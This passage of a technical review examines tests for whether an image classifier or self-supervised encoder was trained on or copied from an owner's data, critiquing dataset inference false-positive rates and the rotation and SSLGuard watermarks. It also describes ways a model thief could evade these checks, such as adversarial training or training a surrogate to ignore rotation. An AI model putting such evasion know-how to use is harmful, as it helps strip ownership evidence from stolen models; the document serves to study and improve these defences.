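The theorem uses the artificial data of Maini and colleagues, in which *D* coordinates are pure noise with variance σ². A linear classifier trains on *m* points. The tester takes *k* of the owner's training points and *k* fresh ones, measures how far each group lies on the correct side of the decision boundary on average, and subtracts the fresh points' average from the training points' average. The expected difference is *D*σ² for the owner's classifier and zero for an independent one, but the independent classifier's measured difference varies by chance, with variance 2*mD*σ⁴/*k*.

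Szyller and colleagues have the tester accuse whenever the difference exceeds *D*σ²/2, halfway between the two expected values. The probability that an independent classifier crosses that line is

$$P(\text{false accusation}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\sigma^2/2}{\sqrt{2mD\sigma^4/k}}\right) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *D* = 10, *m* = 50,000 and *k* = 10,000, the numerator is about 316 and the denominator about 632, which gives 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.309. With ten images, the number that often sufficed in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, the probability is 0.494.

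These figures depend on *D* being small. With the 900 noise coordinates of the original example and the same *m* and *k* = 10,000, the formula gives about one in a million. Szyller and colleagues reply that so much noise would ruin the classifier. They assume a weak signal and show that accuracy then cannot exceed Φ(10/√*D*), which is 99.92% for *D* = 10 but only 62% for *D* = 1,000. But with the noise variance of 0.0625 and the 500 training points in their own example, their accuracy formula allows at most 59% even when *D* = 10, far below the 99.92% limit. So it's hard to see *D* = 10 as the realistic case.

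The halfway line is a bigger problem, because it ignores how noisy the measurement is. A tester who wants a false positive rate of 5% would place the line 1.645 standard errors above zero, wherever that happens to fall. The false positive rate is then 5% for every *k*, and a small sample leads to missed thefts instead. For *D* = 10 and *m* = 50,000, the two rules compare roughly as follows:

| Images from each group | False accusations, halfway line | False accusations, calibrated line | Thefts caught, calibrated line |
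|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 5% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 5% | 26% |
| 50,000 | 13% | 5% | about 70% |

The theorem therefore shows that a handful of images can't distinguish the owner from a stranger in this setting. This is a limitation, but a t-test then gives a large p-value, so the suspect isn't accused.

For neural networks, Szyller and colleagues start from a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how differently a network can behave on its training data and on new data from the same source. They derive that two networks of the same structure, trained on different samples from one source, have nearly the same expected margin (distance from the boundary) with a probability of at least one half. They conclude that dataset inference accuses an independent network with a probability of at least one half, however many images the tester uses. This doesn't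 seem to follow, because dataset inference compares two groups of images within one suspect model, so a resemblance between two models does not trigger it. And if the bound were tight enough to matter, the owner's own network would also have nearly the same margins on its training images as on new ones, and the test would find no difference between the two groups in any model.

### The experiments with real classifiers

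The experiments can't be explained away so easily. Szyller and colleagues again split the CIFAR10 training images into random halves of 25,000 and gave one half to the owner and the other to a stranger. The 10,000 official test images served as the held-out set. As in the original method, a small network, the scorer, learned from the owner's images and the held-out images how to turn boundary distances into scores. The tester then scored ten of the owner's images and ten held-out images on each suspect. The researchers used the official code and changed only the data splits. They did the same with CIFAR100, and repeated everything five times:

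| Classifier | CIFAR10: gap in scores | CIFAR10: p-value | CIFAR100: gap in scores | CIFAR100: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| The stranger's | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Trained on the held-out images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

Revealing more images, up to a hundred, made the false accusation stronger.

The last row is the kind of control Maini and colleagues used to show that the test does not accuse innocent models. Szyller and colleagues object that this control trained on the same held-out images the scorer had learned from, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A more basic problem is that a classifier trained on the held-out images should put them further from its boundaries than the owner's images, so the gap should be negative, as it is here on both datasets. Such a control is almost certain to pass, even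 if the test falsely accuses independent models that did not train on those images.

Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes. One gave the scorer extra examples from the stranger's half, labelled as not the owner's, but the stranger's p-value fell further, to about 10⁻¹¹. The other replaced the two-layer scorer with a four-layer one, but the p-value rose only to 10⁻⁷. They conclude that models trained on data from the same source have margins too similar to tell apart, and that how to avoid the false accusations robustly is an open problem.

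They also found that a thief with the owner's dataset can evade the test through adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to fool the classifier. This makes the classifier's predictions more stable around every image and reduces the difference that the test looks for. The p-values for such thieves were 0.15 on CIFAR10 and 0.43 on CIFAR100, while accuracy fell by 6 and 13 percentage points. But the same strength of adversarial training did not weaken the test in the earlier study by Szyller and Asokan, where p-values were below 10⁻³⁰. In that study the owner had trained their own classifier this way, so the scorer had presumably learned from a model of the same kind. This method of evasion works on decision boundaries, so it does not carry over directly to encoders.

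### Why a random split should protect a stranger

There is a simple argument that these false accusations shouldn't happen. Suppose an arbitrator pools some images and randomly decides which ones the owner trains on and which are held out, and that the suspect's model never depended on that decision. Then the two groups are exchangeable with respect to the suspect's model, which means that, given this model, every way of assigning the "training" and "held-out" labels was equally likely.

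Suppose the suspect model gives four images scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the first two are the owner's training images. Of the six ways to choose two images out of four, this one produces the largest gap between the groups. If the model never trained on the owner's images, each of the six was equally likely, so the probability of a gap this large, called the p-value, is 1/6. With thousands of images, the tester can reshuffle which images are tagged as the owner's training images many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. For a model that never trained on the owner's images, the real gap lands in the top 5% of reshuffles no more than 5% of the time. A t-test approximates this calculation when the groups are large.

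The argument holds even if the stranger's data looks like the owner's, as it would if both had photographed the same street with the same camera. Even near-duplicates don't bias the test if they are as likely to resemble a held-out image as a training image. In Szyller and colleagues' experiment, the stranger trained on neither of the groups being compared, yet the test gave p-values around 10⁻⁸. A calibrated test on exchangeable groups would not do that, so either the test must have been miscalibrated or the groups must not have been exchangeable.

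The fixed threshold explains the false accusations in the theorem but not those in the experiments, which used a hypothesis test on the scores. Another possible cause is the scorer, which is trained on images with known tags. If the tester then uses the same images for the verdict, a scorer that has memorised some of their tags can reproduce them for any suspect. Szyller and colleagues note that the held-out dataset is used both to train the scorer and to reach the verdict, but their description doesn't make clear whether individual images were used for both. Neither of their fixes removes the overlap.

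The third possibility is that the groups were unequal from the start. The researchers drew the owner's and the stranger's halves at random, but the held-out images were the official test set, and official splits are not always random. Dziedzic and colleagues merged SVHN's official training and test images and drew a new 80/20 split before training their encoder, because the two official sets do not follow the same distribution. They couldn't do this for their ImageNet owner, a published encoder that had already been trained on the official training set. The classifier experiments used new random halves in each of the five runs but kept the same test images, so an oddity in those images would have affected every run.

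Neither explanation is fully satisfying, because the stranger's gap on CIFAR10 was 70% as large as the owner's and ten images were enough to reveal it. It would be surprising if the official CIFAR10 test images were that unusual, or if a small two-layer scorer had memorised that much. A difference in how the code prepared the two groups of images could have the same effect, though that is a guess. A cleaner experiment would pool all 60,000 images, split them randomly among the owner, the stranger and the held-out set, and fit the scorer on images not used for the verdict. If a stranger still failed that test by a wide margin over repeated splits, the fault would almost certainly be in the software or the test's arithmetic.

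### One unlucky split accuses everybody

Exchangeability guarantees the 5% only as an average over all the splits the arbitrator might have drawn, but a real dispute has only one. If the owner's half happens to contain slightly more clear, well-lit pictures, every encoder, including every independent one, is likely to treat the two halves a little differently.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of the variance in the gap comes from the images and is shared by all independent encoders, while the other 10% is specific to each encoder. With a perfectly balanced split, the test would flag about one independent encoder in ten million as stolen. With a split whose shared part is two standard deviations off, it would flag 79% of them, and about 2% of splits are at least that far off. The long-run false accusation rate is still 5%, but almost all the false accusations come from a few bad splits.

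For this reason, testing many independent encoders on a single split doesn't measure the false positive rate properly. The tests all depend on the same split, so the bound for clean records can't be applied to them as if they were separate trials. To find out how often bad splits occur, a researcher has to draw new splits and train new owners' encoders, which takes a lot of computation. The remedy that takes less is to run an encoder known to be independent on the same images and see whether it shows the same gap. An owner can also create the problem deliberately by trying several splits and keeping the most incriminating one, so the rules on forged claims need to address it.

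### Encoders trained on the other half

The density test has the same weakness as the early classifier tests: Dziedzic and colleagues trained all their independent encoders on datasets other than the owner's. They concede that the test could flag an independent encoder as stolen. The evidence on similar data comes from Xie and colleagues, who repeated the half-split experiment with encoders. On CIFAR10, one random half of the training images belonged to the owner, and the official test images were the held-out set. Some suspects had trained on the owner's half or on both halves, and the independent ones had trained on the other half or on the unrelated house numbers of SVHN.

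Xie and colleagues trained ten encoders on each of these four sets, two with each of five methods: SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam, MoCo v3 (a contrastive method that also keeps a slowly changing second copy of the encoder) and DINO (in which one network learns to match the output of another). They did the same for ImageNette, using ten other ImageNet classes as the unrelated data.

Their own test, the one based on crops, combines two measurements. For every image, the tester makes two large crops, which keep 40% to 100% of the picture, and six small ones, which keep 5% to 40%, all with random colour changes and flips. The first measurement is how similar the embeddings of one image's crops are. For a set of images *X*, an encoder *f* and *M* large crops *T*₁, …, *T*<sub>M</sub>, it is the average cosine similarity

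$$S_U = \frac{2}{|X|\,M(M-1)}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{m<n}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(T_m(x)),\,f(T_n(x))\big)$$

The tester computes the same average for pairs of small crops and for pairs of one large and one small crop.

The second measurement concerns pairs of different images. The tester crops every image and lists the similarity of every pair, then repeats this with new crops. The measurement is minus the average absolute difference between the two lists. If a dog and a lorry have a similarity of 0.30 in the first list and 0.34 in the second, that pair contributes −0.04 to the average. A value near zero means that cropping barely changes how similar the encoder's representations of different images are.

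For each measurement and each combination of crop sizes, the tester subtracts the value for held-out images from the value for the owner's images. The tester then multiplies positive differences by a constant *a*, leaves negative ones unchanged, and adds up the results to get one total for each of the two measurements. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the tester does this for 30 random samples, each with 256 of the owner's images and 128 held-out images, which gives 60 totals.

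The owner's shadow encoder, here a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR100, goes through the same procedure with the same images. A one-sided paired t-test then compares the suspect's 60 totals with the shadow's. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's average total is no larger than the shadow's.

The shadow encoder is a low-compute way to correct for an unlucky split. If the owner's images happen to be easier to recognise from a crop, they should be easier for the shadow encoder too, and much of the bias cancels. The cancellation isn't exact, because the suspect may have a different architecture and training method and may respond differently to the same images.

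Xie and colleagues compared their test with the density test and with EncoderMI, a method from 2021 that tries to tell whether one particular image was in an encoder's training set. As Dziedzic and colleagues describe it, the original EncoderMI computes the similarities between all the altered views of an image and feeds them to a classifier, which has learned from a shadow encoder what the similarities look like for training images. Xie and colleagues adapted it into a test of whole datasets by comparing the suspect's similarities with the shadow's. The number of encoders that each test accused on CIFAR10 was:

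| Test | Used the owner's half (20 encoders) | Trained on the other half (10) | Trained on SVHN (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density test | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| EncoderMI, adapted | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Crop similarities | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The adapted EncoderMI failed to distinguish encoders that had trained on the owner's data from those that had not. It flagged every encoder made with SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam or MoCo v3 as stolen, whatever the encoder had trained on, and cleared every DINO encoder. Many of its p-values were so small that they appear as zero in the paper. This is probably because the adapted version compares the general level of similarity in two encoders, which depends heavily on the training method, and doesn't isolate the difference between the owner's images and the held-out ones. On ImageNette, it missed most of the encoders that had used the data, flagging only 3 of 20, along with 2 of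 the 20 that had not. These results are evidence against the adaptation but only weak evidence about the original EncoderMI.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how a test fails when its two groups aren't exchangeable. Xie and colleagues hid a trigger pattern in some of the owner's images before training, then tested whether a suspect encoder's embeddings of images with the trigger were more similar to one another than its embeddings of images without it. The test flagged all six encoders trained on the marked data, but it also flagged 9 of 18 independent encoders, one of them with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁹. Images that share a pattern look more alike, so an encoder can place them closer together even if it wasn't trained on the pattern. Because the images weren't split into the two groups at random, the test has no protection against these false accusations.

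### How good is the clean record?

Twenty encoders in these experiments were trained on the other half of the owner's dataset, ten on CIFAR10 and ten on ImageNette, and the crop test flagged none of them as stolen. By the bound for clean records, that is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%. If false positives come mainly from unlucky splits, the main comparison amounts to only two trials, one split for each dataset, and the bound rises to 78%. Xie and colleagues tried some other splits of CIFAR10, with the owner's share ranging from a tenth upwards, and report that the test still worked. The shadow encoder also makes the worst case less likely. The appendix repeats the CIFAR10 p-values in its ImageNette tables, so only summary figures are available for ImageNette.

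The constant *a* can bias the test even when the owner chooses it honestly in advance. Suppose that the true difference between the owner's images and the held-out images is zero for both encoders, and that the measured differences scatter evenly around zero with a standard deviation of *s*. Because the tester multiplies the positive differences by *a* and not the negative ones, they no longer cancel. For normally distributed differences, the average becomes about

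$$0.4\,(a-1)\,s$$

With *a* = 10,000, the value used for CIFAR10, an innocent encoder whose similarities fluctuate twice as much as the shadow's would have an average gap about twice as large. Given enough samples, the t-test would identify it as stolen just because it is noisier. With *a* = 0.1, the value used for ImageNette, the bias is instead against encoders that fluctuate less than the shadow. Only *a* = 1, which Xie and colleagues used for ImageNet, avoids the bias. It caused no false accusations among the 20 innocent encoders tested on CIFAR10, whose p-values ranged from 0.24 to 0.99, but a suspect in a real dispute could differ more from the shadow than these did. To check this, the paper varied the shadow's batch size, learning rate and weight decay, but only with suspects that had used the data, so the check couldn't reveal a false accusation.

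### Does the density test accuse the innocent?

Jiang and colleagues state in their 2026 paper on ArmSSL that the density test often flags encoders as stolen when they were trained independently on similar data. They give no figures of their own and credit the finding to Shao and colleagues, whose paper proposes a watermark hidden in the explanations of a model's predictions. The claim closely matches Szyller and colleagues' result for classifiers, and it may have begun as a report of that result and later been repeated as a claim about encoders.

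The half-split results, by contrast, are consistent with a calibrated test. The density test made no false accusations there, which means little by itself, but the p-values are more informative than the verdicts. Xie and colleagues report averages of three trials. For a calibrated test on exchangeable groups, these averages should have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The ten p-values for encoders trained on the other half range from 0.27 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

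These ten values match the prediction very closely, though they are few and come from a single split. The official CIFAR10 test images were the held-out set here too, so the result also makes it less likely that peculiarities in those images explain the finding for classifiers. There is currently no good evidence that the density test flags independent encoders trained on similar data more often than it should. The finding for classifiers doesn't automatically apply to the density test, which has no scorer that learns the tags from the owner's model. The tester does fit the test's mixture on some of the owner's images, but fits it anew for each suspect and computes the verdict from other images.

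In the same table, 7 of the 20 p-values for encoders that had used the owner's data are 0.99 or higher. If the density test simply couldn't detect the difference, these p-values would scatter like those of the innocent encoders, and an average of three trials would be that high by chance only about once in 200,000 attempts. These encoders do carry a trace of the training data, but the owner's images lie in less dense regions than the held-out images, the opposite of what Dziedzic and colleagues assumed. Five of the ten published ImageNet encoders also have p-values of 0.99. The test checks only whether training images lie in denser regions, so it counts all these encoders as inconclusive.

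A two-sided test that accuses whenever the p-value is below 0.05 or above 0.95 would have caught 12 of the 20 CIFAR10 encoders instead of 4, and still accused none of the 20 innocent ones. This interpretation was made after seeing the results, so it would need to be confirmed on new encoders. It is also unclear why the sign flips. BYOL and SimSiam both train without negative pairs, but three of the four BYOL encoders strongly show the expected sign and none of the four SimSiam encoders does.

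### Using the data is not copying the encoder

A test of this kind, even if perfectly calibrated, protects someone who used none of the owner's images from a false accusation, but not someone who trained a new encoder on the same images. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to the crop test. They argue that the gap appears in every encoder trained on the dataset, so it can't show that anyone took a particular encoder, which is what an encoder's owner usually wants to know. Xie and colleagues would probably agree, since they built the test for owners of datasets.

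The verdict depends on how the suspect encoder came about:

| History of the suspect encoder | Used the owner's images | Copied the owner's encoder | What a good data test should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on similar images | No | No | Nothing |
| Trained from scratch on the same images, with a licence | Yes | No | Use of the data |
| Trained from scratch on a leaked copy of the images | Yes | No | Use of the data |
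| Taken from the owner as a file of weights | Through the owner's training | Yes | Use of the data |
| Extracted with other images | Only through the owner's embeddings | Yes | Perhaps a faint trace |

The second, third and fourth rows give the same result, although one suspect has done nothing wrong and the other two have taken different things. To show that the suspect encoder derives from theirs, and doesn't just reflect their images, the owner has to rule out the second and third rows with other evidence, such as access logs, contracts with data suppliers, or the suspect's training records. An owner who can show only that the images leaked may still have a claim, but only about the images.

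Partial overlap makes this harder. Xie and colleagues report that their test worked even when the owner's images made up only a tenth of the suspect's training set. This sensitivity helps dataset owners, but when two companies each collect images from the web, a modest, lawful overlap could be enough for a positive result. The arbitrator could remove the shared images before the test, but only if the suspect discloses their training data.

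Szyller and colleagues raise the case of a vendor that generates synthetic data from one source and sells each client a separate batch. If the owner randomly splits their own batch into training and held-out images, the exchangeability argument applies to the other client, and a calibrated test should clear them. An innocent client is still safe if the vendor reuses some items across batches, because the owner's training and held-out images are equally likely to be among the reused items. An innocent client is at risk when the owner trains on the whole batch and then buys fresh images for the held-out set. The other client's encoder may have trained on some of the owner's training images but none of the held-out ones, and the test will then indicate that it used the owner's data.

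## Watermarks meant to survive extraction: the rotation task and SSLGuard

To watermark an encoder, the owner plants something in it that an innocent party would have no reason to reproduce, so the evidence doesn't depend on who else had the training images. But the watermark survives extraction only if it is passed to the surrogate through the embeddings of whatever images the thief chose to send.

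### Why copying loses an ordinary watermark

An ordinary watermark is a response to a trigger, and the thief's queries don't contain the trigger. The thief never sees the response, so the surrogate doesn't learn it. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a tiny classifier. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should output 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, the owner also wants the output 1 whenever *x*₂ = −1, which never happens in normal use. This network does both:

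$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

*R* leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. After rounding, σ gives 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative totals. For normal inputs the total simplifies to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. At *x*₂ = −1 the total is *x*₁, so the output is 1, as the owner wanted.

A thief who queries this network with normal inputs and trains on the answers gets a copy whose total is 0.96*x*₁ + 1.08*x*₂ − 1, which is nearly the same rule. But at *x*₂ = −1 the copy's total is 0.96*x*₁ − 1, which is never above −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the watermark is lost, even though the thief didn't try to remove it. Many networks agree with the owner's on normal inputs but disagree with it at −1, and nothing in the thief's training data makes training more likely to produce one that agrees at both.

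The same thing happened with real classifiers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinary watermark worked on 99.98% of the trigger images in the owner's classifier but on only 0.31% in the copy. The thief had queried with the owner's training images, and the copy was only a quarter of a percentage point less accurate than the original. Jia and colleagues instead train the classifier to process trigger images much as it processes ordinary images of the target class, so that a copy can't learn one without the other. The watermark then worked on 66% of trigger images in the MNIST copy, but on only 19% in a CIFAR10 copy. Their method needs a target class, which an encoder doesn't have.

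### A private task in every embedding

Dziedzic and colleagues, in their study of extraction, proposed a watermark that needs no trigger. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore alterations such as cropping and recolouring. The owner secretly picks one further alteration and trains the encoder to record it in the embedding instead. Every embedding the thief collects should then contain some of this information. Dziedzic and colleagues used rotation:

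1. For each training image, the owner makes one view turned by a random angle between 0° and 180°, and another turned by between 180° and 360°.
2. A small two-layer network, the augmentation predictor, receives the embedding of each view and predicts which half of the circle the angle came from.
3. The owner trains the encoder and the predictor together, so that the encoder does well on this task as well as on the usual contrastive one.

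To test a suspect encoder, the owner rotates training images in the same way, collects the suspect's embeddings and runs them through the predictor. An encoder that has nothing to do with the owner's should give about 50% correct predictions. A t-test compares the suspect's accuracy with that of an independent encoder. The results for surrogates were:

| Dataset | Queries | Gap in accuracy | t-value | p-value |
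|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 9.81 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| SVHN | 10,000 | 0.06 | 8.22 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 0.09 | 10.64 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The watermark survives extraction, but weakly. Across three loss functions and between 10,000 and 70,000 queries, surrogates scored between 54% and 64% as long as the thief didn't rotate the query images. Even a small gap above 50% is easy to detect with enough images. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.5/√*n* for *n* images, so a surrogate that scores 55% reaches the one-sided 5% threshold with roughly 270 images.

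Rotating the query images usually made the watermark stronger in the thief's surrogate. Surrogates trained with two of the three loss functions scored 74% to 79%, presumably because they were trained directly on the owner's embeddings of rotated images. With the third, a contrastive loss, rotation raised the score by at most four percentage points.

The false positive rate is much less certain. The t-values and p-values in the table fit a two-sided test with 58 degrees of freedom, consistent with thirty measurements each of the surrogate and the comparison encoder. The tiny p-values therefore show that each surrogate differs from the comparison encoder, and Dziedzic and colleagues seem to have used only one comparison encoder. Another independent encoder that happened to score 57% would look like a copy. By the bound for clean records, correctly clearing one innocent encoder is compatible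 with a false positive rate of up to 95%.

### Two heavy assumptions

Dziedzic and colleagues say the scheme depends on two "heavy assumptions". One is that honestly trained encoders don't contain this information about rotation. That is doubtful, since predicting an image's rotation is a published way to train encoders without labels.

Such encoders are probably protected because the predictor was trained on the owner's embeddings. An independent encoder may record rotation too, but in a different arrangement of numbers, which the predictor can't decode. This would also protect a thief who shuffles the numbers in each embedding before returning it, one of the disguises that the density test resisted. The shuffling should reduce the predictor's accuracy to about 50%. The owner could train a new predictor on the suspect's embeddings, but the new predictor might then find rotation in innocent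 encoders.

The other assumption is that a thief can't guess the secret task and remove it without practically training an encoder from scratch. Dziedzic and colleagues think removal is unlikely to succeed because the thief has no labels, and they leave a full treatment to future work. For rotation, this seems too optimistic. A thief who suspects a rotation watermark could send upright images to the owner's service and train the surrogate to give rotated copies the same embeddings. This needs no extra queries and teaches the surrogate to ignore rotation. Whether it would remove enough of the watermark is untested, but a thief would only have to try a short list of obvious alterations.

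The owner also has to train the encoder with the predictor from the start. Dziedzic and colleagues, in the dataset inference paper, count this among the main disadvantages of watermarks, because retraining a large encoder to add one is impractical.

### What the owner prepares for SSLGuard

SSLGuard, by Cong and colleagues, watermarks a trained encoder by fine-tuning it. They marked three published ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, one with SimCLR, one with BYOL, and one with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from a queue of recent images. Marking each encoder took 10.7 to 17.5 hours on a single A100 GPU, far less computation than the original training.

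The owner first draws a secret vector of 256 random numbers and sets aside some private images. Cong and colleagues used 100 images, twenty from each of five ImageNet classes. The owner then covers part of each image, 35% in most experiments, with a trigger. The trigger starts as random coloured pixels, which change during training. These covered images make up the verification set.

The last component is a decoder, a three-layer network that turns an embedding of 2,048 numbers into a vector of 256. Training aims to make the watermarked encoder's embeddings of verification images decode to vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the secret vector, and all other embeddings decode to vectors roughly at right angles to it. The verification set, the decoder and the secret vector together form the owner's key.

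### Rehearsing the theft

The owner uses three encoders during training. The clean encoder *F* stays fixed. The watermarked encoder *F*<sub>\*</sub> starts as a copy of *F*. The shadow encoder *F*<sub>s</sub> imitates a thief's surrogate, and in the experiments it was another ResNet-50.

Write *G* for the decoder and *s* for the secret vector. For an encoder *E* and an image *x*, the quantity that matters is the cosine similarity between the decoded vector and the secret vector:

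$$c_E(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(G(E(x)),\, s\big)$$

SSLGuard combines three loss terms, each computed over a set of images *D*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D,E) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} c_E(x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D,E) = \Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} c_E(x)\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(D,E',E'') = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(E'(x),\,E''(x)\big)$$

The correlation loss pulls the decoded vectors towards the secret vector, while the uncorrelation loss brings their average similarity to that vector close to zero. The matching loss makes two encoders give similar embeddings for the same images.

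Let *D*<sub>v</sub> be the verification set and *D*<sub>t</sub> a set of ordinary images, for which Cong and colleagues used 50,000 unlabelled images from STL-10. Each round of training has three updates, in this order:

1. The shadow encoder trains to match the watermarked encoder on ordinary images, with the loss *L*<sub>match</sub>(*D*<sub>t</sub>, *F*<sub>\*</sub>, *F*<sub>s</sub>). This is the rehearsed theft.
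2. The trigger and the decoder change so that both the watermarked encoder and the shadow encoder reveal the secret vector on verification images. The clean encoder should not reveal it, and none of the three should reveal it on ordinary images.
3. The watermarked encoder changes so that it reveals the secret vector on verification images but not on ordinary ones, while its embeddings of ordinary images stay close to the clean encoder's.

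The losses for the last two updates are

$$\mathcal{L}_{TD} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v,F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v,F_s) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_v,F) + \sum_{E\in\{F,F_*,F_s\}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t,E)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(D_t,F,F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(D_v,F_*) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncorr}}(D_t,F_*)$$

Like a real surrogate, the shadow encoder never trains on an image with the trigger, so it doesn't learn to recognise it. The second update instead adjusts the trigger until the shadow encoder responds to it. In Jia and colleagues' tiny classifier, the owner fixed the watermark at *x*₂ = −1, where the copy's output turned out to differ from the original's. SSLGuard in effect searches for an unusual input on which a copy's output still matches the original's.

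### The watermark rate and its two thresholds

To test a suspect encoder, the owner submits the verification images, decodes the embeddings and counts how many decoded vectors are close to the secret vector. The watermark rate is the fraction that are:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{x\in D_v}\mathbb{1}\big[c_E(x) > 0.5\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The owner declares the encoder stolen if the watermark rate is above a second threshold, also 0.5. For example, if four verification images have similarities of 0.93, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.42, three pass, the watermark rate is 0.75, and the owner declares the encoder stolen. The test took about two seconds.

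Cong and colleagues use geometry rather than a p-value to argue that SSLGuard is unlikely to make false accusations. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. They take this idea from *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013), which works out the distribution of such angles.

The size of the effect can be derived from a random vector of length 1 in *n* dimensions. Its cosine similarity with a fixed vector of length 1 is its coordinate along that vector. The squares of its *n* coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/*n*. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. As *n* grows, its distribution approaches a normal curve. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result back to Borel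 and states it for the angle itself.

With 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a similarity of 0.5 is eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a value that high is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ under a normal approximation and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the exact formula. These probabilities are for one image, and a verdict of theft requires more than half of the images to pass.

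### Why a trained decoder weakens the calculation

The calculation assumes that the decoded vectors point in random directions, independently of the secret vector. Although the secret vector is random, the owner has trained the decoder to output it. In an extreme case, a decoder could ignore its input and always output the secret vector, which would give every encoder a watermark rate of 1.

The uncorrelation loss rules out this extreme case, but it uses only the clean encoder and versions of it, so training does not constrain the decoder's outputs for embeddings from an unrelated encoder. Those outputs also may not spread over all 256 dimensions. If they varied in effectively ten random dimensions that included the secret direction, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.32, and about 6% of outputs would have a cosine above 0.5.

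The uncorrelation loss also doesn't guarantee a low watermark rate, because it squares the average similarity rather than the similarity of each image. An encoder with a similarity of 0.6 on sixty images and −0.9 on the other forty has an average of exactly zero, which minimizes the loss, but its watermark rate is 0.6. This didn't happen with the clean encoders in the experiments.

Requiring more than half of the images to pass adds less protection than it seems to, because the verification images all share the same trigger and their embeddings tend to be alike. Jiang and colleagues found that in a watermarked encoder the embeddings of trigger images have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for ordinary images of the same class. This similarity also makes the watermark easier to detect. An independent encoder probably groups the trigger images less tightly, but they still have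 a third of their area in common. If one crosses the threshold by accident, many others may well too, so a hundred images could amount to only a few independent trials.

So the eight standard deviations mean that somebody guessing at random is very unlikely to hit the secret vector. They are not a false positive rate, and experiments are needed to measure how often the complete test would accuse an innocent party.

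### Few clean encoders

In the experiments, all three clean encoders had a watermark rate of 0.00, and all three watermarked encoders had a rate of 1.00. The zeros are weak evidence, however, because each clean encoder was tested with the key made from it, and training had explicitly pushed that encoder's decoded vectors away from the secret vector.

A better test is to use each key on encoders that were not used to make it. Cong and colleagues tried each of the three keys on the other two watermarked encoders, and the rate was 0.00 in all six cases. Six independent trials with this result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%. But only three encoders were involved, so the bound of 63% for three trials is probably more appropriate.

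One strength of these six results is that the encoders all had the same architecture and were trained independently on ImageNet. A good dataset inference test would have flagged them for using the same data, but SSLGuard cleared them. However, no two used the same training method. A second SimCLR encoder, trained on the same images from a different random starting point, would have been a harder test.

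The true false positive rate may be very low. An independent encoder arranges its embeddings differently, so there is no obvious reason for the decoder to map them to the secret vector. Checking this on dozens of published encoders would be quick, since each test takes seconds.

### Results on extracted copies

Cong and colleagues extracted each watermarked encoder in three ways. In all of them, the thief trained the surrogate to maximise the cosine similarity between its embeddings and the watermarked encoder's. They also repeated one attack on encoders that they had marked without a shadow encoder. The watermark rates of the surrogates were:

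| Query images | Surrogate | Shadow encoder in training? | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 STL-10 images used for marking | ResNet-50 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The 50,000 STL-10 images used for marking | ResNet-101 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 other STL-10 images | ResNet-50 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The 50,000 STL-10 images used for marking | ResNet-50 | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

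The last row, without a shadow encoder, is probably the most informative. The key still worked on the watermarked encoders themselves but failed completely on every copy, as the argument about missing triggers predicts. The copies still performed well. The BYOL copy in that row reached 94.5% accuracy on STL-10, about the same as the original. With a shadow encoder, the watermark survives almost perfectly, and its signal is far stronger than the few percentage points left by the rotation task. The size of the trigger made little difference. The rate for BYOL copies was 0.99 when the trigger covered 5% of the image and 1.00 when it covered 50%.

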